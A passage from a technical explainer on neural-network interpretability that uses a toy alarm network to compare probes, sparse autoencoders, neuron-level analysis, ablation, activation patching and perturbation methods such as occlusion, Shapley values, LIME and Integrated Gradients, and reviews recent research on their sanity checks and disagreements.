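The tests have since become routine. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects in pictures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to a newer kind of image classifier and found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomization. Researchers have also applied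 the idea to methods developed since 2018, including sparse autoencoders.

### Probes

A probe tests whether a layer contains information about a concept that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher collects inputs that do and don't involve the concept, records the layer's activations for each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The usual choice is a weighted sum of the activations, converted to a probability:

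p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If p is accurate on inputs outside the probe's training data, the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the concept from other information in the layer.

In the alarm, a probe for "both sensors have tripped" would copy h1. A probe for "sensor a has tripped" can be right on at most seven of the eight inputs. When sensor a trips alone, all three hidden units are 0, as they are when no sensor trips. The hidden layer has therefore lost that information, and no feature attribution would reveal the loss.

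A probe for "sensor a has tripped and someone has pressed the button" would be right every time, by copying h3. The layer holds that information, but the output doesn't depend on it. So even a perfect probe shows only what information the network could use. An inaccurate probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. And because a probe needs labelled examples, it can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

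### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance. They became popular because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes the neuron as the most obvious unit of a network but not a natural one for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

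The main explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons, as long as only a few concepts are active at once. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can have other causes. For example, a network could have no more concepts than neurons but represent them in directions that don't line up with single neurons.

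A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to recover these directions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, it approximates a list of activations h by a sum:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction and each z says how active that direction is. The directions are called features, in a different sense from the input features of earlier sections. There are many more features than neurons, often 16 to 64 times as many. The autoencoder computes each z from h with a weighted sum and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the average of

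|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Minimizing the squared error makes the copy of the activations more accurate, and minimizing the penalty keeps feature activity low. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and label it, for example as "legal terms". When there are tens of thousands of features, they have a language model write the labels.

The alarm shows why an accurate and sparse description can mislead. When its hidden units are not all off, they produce only four patterns: h1 alone, h2 alone, h2 with h3, and all three together. Suppose an autoencoder has at least four features and every direction has length 1, as is common in training. If it uses one feature per unit, the penalty term for the case to explain is 3. If it uses a single feature for "all three on", the penalty term is √3, or about 1.73. The perfect reconstruction with the lowest penalty therefore gives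 each of the four patterns its own feature.

In the case we want to explain, exactly one feature would then be active, with a label like "both sensors and the button". The label would describe the input correctly but leave out the two routes. The training objective favors a compact description of the activations, and the most compact description does not necessarily follow the steps the network takes to compute its output.

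### Sparse autoencoders against random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights test to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They trained autoencoders on both the normal and the randomised models.

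Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each feature, then used only that description to predict which marked words in other texts would activate the feature. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, it did about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, they gave every word fresh random numbers each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test could detect an absence of structure.

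The likely reason is that text already has structure, and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they usually responded to only one or a few. Autoencoders can therefore pick up what training adds, but a high average score doesn't show that they have.

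Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens. In one variant they fixed the directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" variant, the directions could change during training but had to stay fairly close to their random starting values.

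The soft-frozen variant scored nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder on all the standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the copy (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well written descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

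The soft-frozen directions are only partly random, so these numbers are less damning than they look. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning when there are more than 70,000 of them. The fully frozen variants did clearly worse on some tests. They explained only about 0.6 of the variance, and those with fixed directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. But on finding concepts, fixed random directions scored as high as 0.70, equal to the trained autoencoder at the same setting. With so many features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck.

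Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best found 43%. That same autoencoder found 99.9% when every direction was equally common, so failure isn't inevitable. Still, reproducing the activations well is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how autoencoders are tested, not a verdict on the method.

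Researchers can avoid the problem of missing answers by testing whether autoencoders do anything useful that simpler tools can't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes in conditions where readable features might help, such as when data is scarce or mislabelled. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If so, one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder is much weaker.

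### Are single neurons meaningful after all?

The debate over neurons became much more public in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped find some of the original evidence against neurons while at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now interprets it as detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also attributes the confusing neurons in the last layer to flaws in the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

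Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models, with estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The estimates count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these half-neurons have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparently unrelated functions are extensions of an older one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

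In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but that figure and the 90% come from different models and different standards. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job. An ingenious reader can often find a link between two things after the fact. The V shape is a good hypothesis because it predicts that a V-shaped object that is neither a cat nor a car should also excite the neuron.

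A month later, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running calculation. That list makes some next words more likely and others less likely.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for text about the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron seems clearly polysemantic when judged only by these unrelated inputs, even though its effect is the same for both. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

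Shone and Dunlap answered two other common objections. One is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, but they found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They agree that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, but they found that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

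Looking at what a neuron contributes to the output is an improvement over looking only at what activates it. In the alarm example, unit h3 has a clear trigger, sensor a together with the button, and would count as clean on Cammarata's description of a neuron with one main job, but it contributes nothing to the output.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, gave more detailed evidence in a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the chosen experts' neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons let another model tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else.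 In a harder test, which involved predicting activity token by token, the descriptions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching a neuron off. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The result about weak activations seems to depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even in the model that Goodfire tested, the share was 12% once inneratom-ai included a sub-network that is always on. These results don't contradict the claim that single neurons have clear meanings, which inneratom-ai has not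 yet tested. But even if the claim is true, a person explaining one word from a large model would have to combine hundreds of thousands of meanings.

Other critics object to the scale of Cammarata's claims. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the best models' internals at under 0.01%. Hilton and Cammarata could both be largely right, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still not know how they produce an answer together. The evidence so far suggests that individual neurons are much easier to read than most researchers believed in 2023, but it gives much less support to the idea that whole networks are also easier to read.

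Neurons have a clear practical advantage because they come with the model and need no training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text and to steer models' behaviour. As detectors, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. The choice between neurons, probes and autoencoders may therefore depend more on the task than on which is the "true" unit of a network.

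### Why these methods need access to the model

The alarm's whole table of inputs and outputs can also come from a network with a single hidden unit:

output = min(1, max(0, a + b + 2c − 1))

This network sounds the alarm in exactly the same cases, but it does so by adding up the evidence, counting the button twice. It has no separate routes and no idle unit. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by querying them, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs has no basis for explaining them differently. Activation-based methods rightly give different explanations, because the networks work differently inside.

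Activation-based methods can't be model-agnostic, because the information they add to a proxy model isn't in the outputs and has to be read from inside the model. They also depend on the type of model. A random forest has no activations, and Grad-CAM needs feature maps with positions. Probes and sparse autoencoders work on many kinds of network, but researchers have to train new ones for each model and usually for each layer.

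Activation-based methods need different amounts of access to a model. A probe needs only the activations of one layer, which a company could in principle share without releasing its model. Grad-CAM and the usual form of activation maximisation also need derivatives. A customer who can only send queries gets neither activations nor derivatives. They could study an open model that gives similar answers, but its activations would explain the open model and, as the two versions of the alarm show, that explanation may not apply to the original.

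Access is also becoming more valuable for the companies that have it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to break networks down completely towards monitoring them and investigating bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. The team doesn't need a full account of the network for this work, but it needs to know whether the activations it reads affect what the model does.

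## What do perturbations explain, and what do they miss?

Researchers can use perturbation to test whether an input or a hidden unit affects the output, but the result depends on what they change, what they replace it with and which effect they measure.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods all remove inputs and record the effect. The methods differ in three choices:

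1. How to remove an input. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the method has to replace it, for instance with zero, a grey patch, a blurred patch or a value from another case.
2. Which behaviour to measure. This may be the output for one case, the error on that case, or the average error over a whole dataset.
3. How to summarise the effects. With d inputs there are 2^d possible sets to keep, which is far too many to show anyone. Some methods produce feature attributions, and others pick out a small set of influential inputs.

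Any combination of these choices gives a working method. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new ones by mixing them.

Four well-known perturbation methods measure an input's importance in different ways. Occlusion sets one input, or one patch of an image, to zero and records how far the output falls. RISE masks random patches of an image and scores each patch by the model's average output when that patch was visible. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the cases in a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added.

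Applied to the alarm, with all three inputs on, they give these scores:

| Method | Replacement value | Behaviour measured | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | Output for this case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0 | Output for this case | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | Value from a random case | Error over all eight inputs | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Shapley values | 0 | Output for this case | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

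The RISE scores look high because RISE doesn't subtract the average output over all masks, which is 5/8 here. A fourth input with no effect on the output would therefore score 5/8, so only the differences between scores mean much.

Permutation importance describes the alarm in general, not this case. Changing the button changes the output for six of the eight possible inputs, and shuffling changes the button's value half the time, so the button's importance is 3/8. Changing sensor a changes the output for only two of the eight inputs.

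### Why occlusion scores every input 0

Occlusion scores all three inputs zero because the alarm's two routes back each other up, so removing any one input changes nothing. Someone who read these scores as importance would conclude that no input set off the alarm. Removing c together with either a or b silences the alarm.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so the "but-for" test, which asks whether the effect would have happened without the cause, counts neither throw as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination as occurring when a theory recognises a cause that fails the but-for test.

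Occlusion scores of 0 correctly show that no single input was necessary, but they don't mean the inputs were irrelevant. The same thing happens in ordinary data when features carry overlapping information. Covert and colleagues note that removing correlated features one at a time can give them all near-zero scores, even when they matter a great deal together.

Testing pairs of inputs would solve the problem for the alarm. But a model with 1,000 inputs has almost 500,000 pairs, and some effects have more than one backup, so testing pairs would still miss them.

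### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S keep their values and the rest are replaced. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second factor is what i adds to S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

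For the alarm, this means starting with all three inputs off, switching them on one at a time, and giving the credit to whichever input sets off the alarm. There are six possible orders. If the button comes first or second, as it does in four of them, the button gets the credit. If it comes last, the credit goes to whichever sensor comes second, which is a in one order and b in the other. The scores are therefore 1/6 for each sensor and 2/3 for the button.

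Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output with every input on and its output with every input off. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal scores, and an input that never contributes gets 0. If the model's output is the sum of two functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two. No other method of dividing the output among the inputs has all these attractive properties. Covert and colleagues argue that, of the options they compare, Shapley values give the most complete summary.

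An exact calculation is slow because it needs all 2^d sets, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample. Kernel SHAP does this by fitting a linear proxy, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute its answer quickly.

Shapley values avoid occlusion's mistake with the alarm, but because they average over situations with and without the other inputs, they can give the same score to an input that is enough by itself but not necessary and one that is necessary but not enough. The button in the first alarm is of the former kind. Suppose a second alarm sounds only if someone presses the button and at least one sensor has tripped, which makes the button the latter kind. With all three inputs on, the Shapley values for both alarms are 1/6 for each sensor and 2/3 for the button. Occlusion does distinguish the two alarms, scoring the button 0 in the first and 1 in the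 second.

The scores also depend on what replaces a missing input. If the replacement values are drawn at random from the alarm's eight possible input combinations instead of always being 0, the Shapley values become 1/12 for each sensor and 5/24 for the button. The button's score falls from four times a sensor's to two and a half times.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different output. The method looks for the smallest such change:

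x′ = the input closest to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

For a rejected loan application, x′ might be the same application with a slightly higher income. Covert and colleagues describe an influential version by Wachter and colleagues (2017) that shows users how adjusting a few features would change the result. For images, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes "evidence counterfactuals", the smallest regions whose removal changes the label.

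For the alarm, the search finds no single change that works, so it moves on to pairs. Switching off the button and sensor a works, and so does switching off the button and sensor b. Both answers are correct, but a user who sees only one will probably think the other sensor had no effect. Covert and colleagues point out that, in general, showing every feature's influence takes many counterfactuals. One may still be enough for a loan applicant, who often wants to know only one achievable change.

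Another approach is to search for the smallest set of inputs that keeps the output the same when all other inputs are removed. The button alone is enough, and so are the two sensors together. These two sets describe how the alarm works better than any of the scores do. However, these methods usually return only one set, and a search for the smallest would return the button and omit the sensors.

The removal sets can also be turned into scores. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses a measure called the degree of responsibility. In the kind of causal model it uses, an input's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest removal set that includes it, counting only sets that change the output and have no unnecessary members. For each of the alarm's three inputs, the smallest such set has two members, so each input scores 1/2. Unlike occlusion, this measure credits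 the sensors, but it treats the button as no more important than either of them.

### Ablating parts of the network

These methods change only the inputs, so they can't distinguish the alarm from its one-unit version. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something inside the model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls ablation the simplest intervention on a neural network, whether artificial or biological.

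In the case being explained, ablating h1 or h2 alone changes nothing, because the other unit still triggers the alarm. Ablating both stops the alarm. Ablating h3 makes no difference on any input, whether alone or with other units. These results answer the question that the activations left open, but only because the researcher tried ablating pairs. Single ablations give all three units a score of 0, so they don't distinguish the two working units from h3.

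Large networks also have backups. Mueller describes "backup heads" in language models, which take over when researchers ablate the components that normally do a job. In the rock example, this is as if Suzy's rock hit first and Billy's would have arrived a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. It is easier to detect than overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the first component, see some effect, and then look for what has taken over. With two simultaneous causes, ablating either one gives no hint of where to look.

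When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often push the output in the same direction, but their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. A small effect is still hard to interpret. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that later components may compensate for an ablated one, so the measured effect partly reflects how well the network compensates.

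Mueller recommends activating components as well as ablating them. For the alarm, activating one unit at a time reveals both routes and the idle unit in three tests. With all the inputs off, setting either h1 or h2 to 1 sounds the alarm, while setting h3 to 1 does nothing.

Researchers often perturb a language model by replacing an activation with one from another input, which is called activation patching. They might run the model on "The manager", where the next word should be "is", and copy in one component's activation from "The managers", where the next word should be "are". If the model becomes more likely to continue with "are", that component probably carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

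Another option is to measure an intermediate value, such as h1, instead of the final output. Switching off sensor a changes h1 from 1 to 0, even though the alarm still sounds.

Mueller used this approach on Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had traced how the model continues numbered lists and found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item. But that study kept only features that affected the final output, so it didn't show how the model computed this feature. Mueller instead measured the feature's own activation and found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, later ones detect sequences of numbers, and then others detect increasing sequences. Including such steps makes the explanation longer, because many features affect other features without affecting the output.

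Even when an ablation changes the output, it doesn't show how the model uses the ablated concept. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), ablation studies are meant to determine only whether a model uses a concept.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Setting a sensor to 0 in the alarm produces an ordinary input, since it is normal for a sensor not to have tripped. But putting a grey square in the middle of a photograph produces an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, so the model's response may be poor evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs. The same problem occurs with tables, where shuffling the ages in a dataset can produce a record of a ten-year-old with a mortgage.

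*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. Masking can only replace a feature, not remove it, so the output always depends on both the remaining input and the replacement. A black patch might look like a black object, and a classifier may even use the shape of the mask to make its prediction.

This also undermines a common test of feature attributions, in which the highest-scoring pixels are masked to see whether the model's performance falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a finding by Hooker and colleagues that the fall can come entirely from the model's poor performance on strange images rather than from the loss of important pixels. The test can also be circular, because an attribution method that fills gaps with grey will tend to score well on a test that does the same.

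Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how badly masking affects a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. They masked the inputs of two kinds of network for tabular data and four image classifiers, and calculated the calibration error at different levels of masking, where 0 is perfect. The image classifiers' worst errors ranged from 0.037 to 0.418. Blurring the image was much less harmful than blacking out parts of it for three of the classifiers, but the two were almost equally harmful for ResNet-50, which had the highest errors.

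Their remedy, ReCalX, adjusts the confidence separately for each level of masking. It divides the model's class scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the score for class k, and a larger T makes the model less confident. ReCalX learns each T from masked examples with known labels. The classes keep their order, so the model's top answer doesn't change. ReCalX cut the worst calibration error by 80–97% for the image classifiers. A single T learned from unmasked images was much less reliable, and raised one classifier's worst error from 0.262 to 0.306.

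Recalibration also changed which features appeared important. On an electricity dataset, Decker and colleagues removed the three top-ranked features and retrained the network. Its loss rose by 33% when they used the recalibrated ranking, compared with 24% for the original one. This shows that the recalibrated ranking was better at finding features that help predict the answer. It is weaker evidence about which features the original network used, because a retrained network may rely on different ones.

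### Filling the gap with something plausible

A more direct remedy is to replace the missing part with something realistic. For images, inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with, say, more grass. Covert and colleagues give a theoretical argument for this approach. If a model's outputs are probabilities, averaging the output over the likely values of the missing inputs, given the remaining inputs, is the only way to remove inputs that is consistent with both the laws of probability and the distribution of the data.

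Generating plausible replacements for removed inputs requires building a second model and checking that it works. A more basic problem is that an input can get credit even if the black box ignores it. Suppose a light comes on whenever someone presses an alarm's button, but the light isn't connected to the alarm. If a method removes the button and keeps the light, the only plausible replacement is "pressed", because the light is on. The alarm keeps sounding, so the light gets some of the credit.

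Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing replacements to suit the purpose. Plausible replacements help reveal hidden influences, such as a feature that stands in for race. Replacements that ignore correlations between features may be better for learning how the model calculates its output, even though some of the resulting inputs will be unrealistic.

### Masking the model instead of the image

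In October 2025, Chanchal and colleagues proposed Activation-Deactivation, a method that avoids having to choose a replacement for the masked part of an image. It leaves the image unchanged and switches off the activations that come from that part. Their version for convolutional networks is called ConvAD.

ConvAD gives the network the original image together with a map showing which pixels to ignore. Each position in a convolutional layer combines a small window of positions from the layer before, so ConvAD computes the fraction of that window that is unmasked. It keeps the activation if the fraction is above a threshold and sets it to 0 otherwise. It then repeats this at the next layer with the updated map. In the experiments the threshold was 0, so ConvAD switched off only positions whose whole window was masked. The network needs no retraining, and Chanchal and colleagues prove that its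 output is unchanged when nothing is masked.

ConvAD was tested on three image classifiers, mainly with ReX, a tool that looks for a small part of an image that is enough to produce the original label. Each part was then pasted onto 100 other backgrounds to measure how often the classifier still gave that label. On plain backgrounds, the parts found with ConvAD were usually the most robust, beating those found with the best masking colour by 30–40%. They also transferred better to other classifiers. The classifiers kept the label much less often on backgrounds taken from real photographs, and only about 20% of the time at the strictest confidence setting.

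Size may explain some of the improvement, because a larger part of the image is easier to recognise anywhere. At the strictest setting, ConvAD's explanations for ResNet-50 covered an average of 24% of the image, compared with 11% for black masks and 13% for masks of the average colour. But ConvAD also selected partly different regions. Its explanations overlapped with those from masking by at most 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they had fully contained the black-mask explanations, the average sizes would imply an overlap of about 0.63.

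The robustness test also has an off-distribution problem, since a piece of a photograph pasted onto a plain background is an unusual image. The test shows that the piece is enough to produce the label elsewhere, but not that the classifier relied on it in the original photograph. ConvAD needs access to the network's internals and works only on convolutional networks, and masked pixels can still affect the result where a window covers both masked and unmasked areas.

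### Unusual activations

Switching off activations can put a network into an unusual state. The alarm's hidden units produce only five patterns over its eight inputs. In the case being explained, ablating h2 leaves h1 and h3 on, and ablating both h1 and h2 leaves only h3 on. Neither pattern occurs naturally, because h3 is active only when h2 is.

This does no harm in the alarm, because the output ignores h3. But suppose its designer had added the term max(0, h3 − h2) to the sum that produces the output. This term is 0 for all eight inputs, so the alarm would behave exactly as before. If a researcher then ablated h1 and h2, the term would become 1 and the alarm would keep sounding. The researcher would probably conclude that h3 is a third way to trigger the alarm, although h3 never triggers it unless someone intervenes.

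Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, draw the same distinction. They call an unusual activation harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour without the researcher noticing. They tested three common ways of changing activations, including replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's copy, and all three moved the activations away from their normal distribution. Researchers therefore can't assume that the resulting explanations are right, although they may be.

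Using realistic values for each unit doesn't solve the problem, because the combination may still be unrealistic. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which two units' normal activations fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first unit's value from the circle's rightmost point and the second's from its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the circle. Averages can also be unrealistic. Mueller notes that if the normal activations lie only on the edge of the circle, their average is the centre, which is not a normal activation. Similarly, replacing h1 and h2 with their averages over the alarm's eight inputs gives an output of 3/4, which no real input produces.

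Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty for unusual activations when training the method that chooses what to change. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without reducing the method's accuracy. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the penalty reduces unusual activations in general but doesn't target the pernicious ones. Replacing a whole layer's activations with those from another real input would guarantee a normal pattern in that layer, but it couldn't show which unit made the difference.

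## Why do the three families overlap, and why do their methods disagree?

LIME is both a perturbation-based method and a proxy method because it trains its proxy on altered copies of the input. Several methods that look quite different share this design, and much of their disagreement comes from differences in the details.

### Eight methods that fit a linear model

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the black box near the case being explained. They call this local function approximation:

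g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

Here x₀ is the case, f is the black box and G is the set of linear models. The random change to the case, ξ, is drawn from the neighbourhood distribution Z. The loss ℓ measures how badly a linear model g in G matches f on the changed input. The eight methods differ only in Z and ℓ.

LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all switch features off and use squared error. In the alarm's case all three inputs are on, so switching inputs off produces the eight rows of the alarm's table. The methods give those rows different weights, and so get different answers:

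| Method | How the copies count | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide neighbourhood | All eight equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | Each input switched off divides the weight by 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| KernelSHAP | All-on and all-off must match exactly, the other six count equally | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Occlusion | Only copies with one input off, compared with the original | 0 | 0 | 0 |

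KernelSHAP's weight for a copy with k of its M features on is

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when every feature is on or every feature is off, which forces the proxy to match the black box exactly on those two copies. With this weighting, least squares gives the Shapley values.

As LIME's neighbourhood narrows, its scores for the alarm approach occlusion's, because almost all the weight falls on copies in which the alarm still sounds. Changing only the neighbourhood can therefore move the button's score from 3/4 to almost 0.

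Occlusion fits the scheme less naturally than the other two. Its linear model has to match the drop in output when one feature is turned off. Each weight depends on only one drop, so the fitted model is just a list of the drops, and calling occlusion a proxy method is correct but adds little.

### Gradients as very small perturbations

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes:

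gradient for feature i ≈ [f(x with feature i raised by h) − f(x)] / h, for a very small h

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny perturbation. Software can calculate all of a neural network's gradients in one backward pass, which is much faster than changing each feature separately but requires access to the network.

A raw gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the case, and it can fluctuate sharply from one point to the next. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight line from a reference input, often all zeros, to the case. With zeros as the reference, the score is

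score for feature i = x_i × average gradient for feature i along the line

Saturation makes all of the alarm's raw gradients 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by raising all three inputs together from 0 to 1. Only the button affects the output up to 1/2, and all three inputs affect it between 1/2 and 2/3. At 2/3 the sum h1 + h2 reaches the cap, so raising the inputs further doesn't change the output. The resulting scores are 1/6 for each sensor and 2/3 for the button, the same as the Shapley values.

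This match is a coincidence. The one-unit version of the alarm gives the same outputs for all eight real inputs, but Integrated Gradients scores its three sensors 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The scores differ because the method relies on fractional inputs such as 0.4, which no sensor sends and to which the two networks respond differently.

Han and colleagues include gradient methods in their scheme by using a loss that compares the gradients of f and g instead of their outputs. A linear model's gradient equals its weights at every input, so the weights that minimise the average squared difference are the average of the black box's gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. For Integrated Gradients, the random change scales the whole input, and the chain rule gives the extra factor x_i.

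| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features switched off at random, with similar copies counting more | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off at random, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Fall in output |
| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed noise added to each feature | Gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | All features multiplied by the same random fraction | Gradient |

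The other three methods are closely related to SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Vanilla Gradients, which uses the raw gradient, is SmoothGrad with the noise reduced to almost nothing. Gradient × Input is Integrated Gradients restricted to fractions of the input very close to 1. C-LIME, a continuous form of LIME, uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but matches the model's outputs instead of its gradients.

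Han and colleagues also checked this result by explaining 100 predictions of life expectancy with seven of the methods, using both standard software and their own formula. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores.

### Why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree

SmoothGrad needs a model's gradients, while C-LIME needs only its outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the two methods still converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows.

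C-LIME adds normally distributed noise with variance σ² to each feature and fits an ordinary linear model to the outputs. In a least-squares fit with independent noise, the weight for feature i is

w_i = cov(f(a), a_i) / σ²

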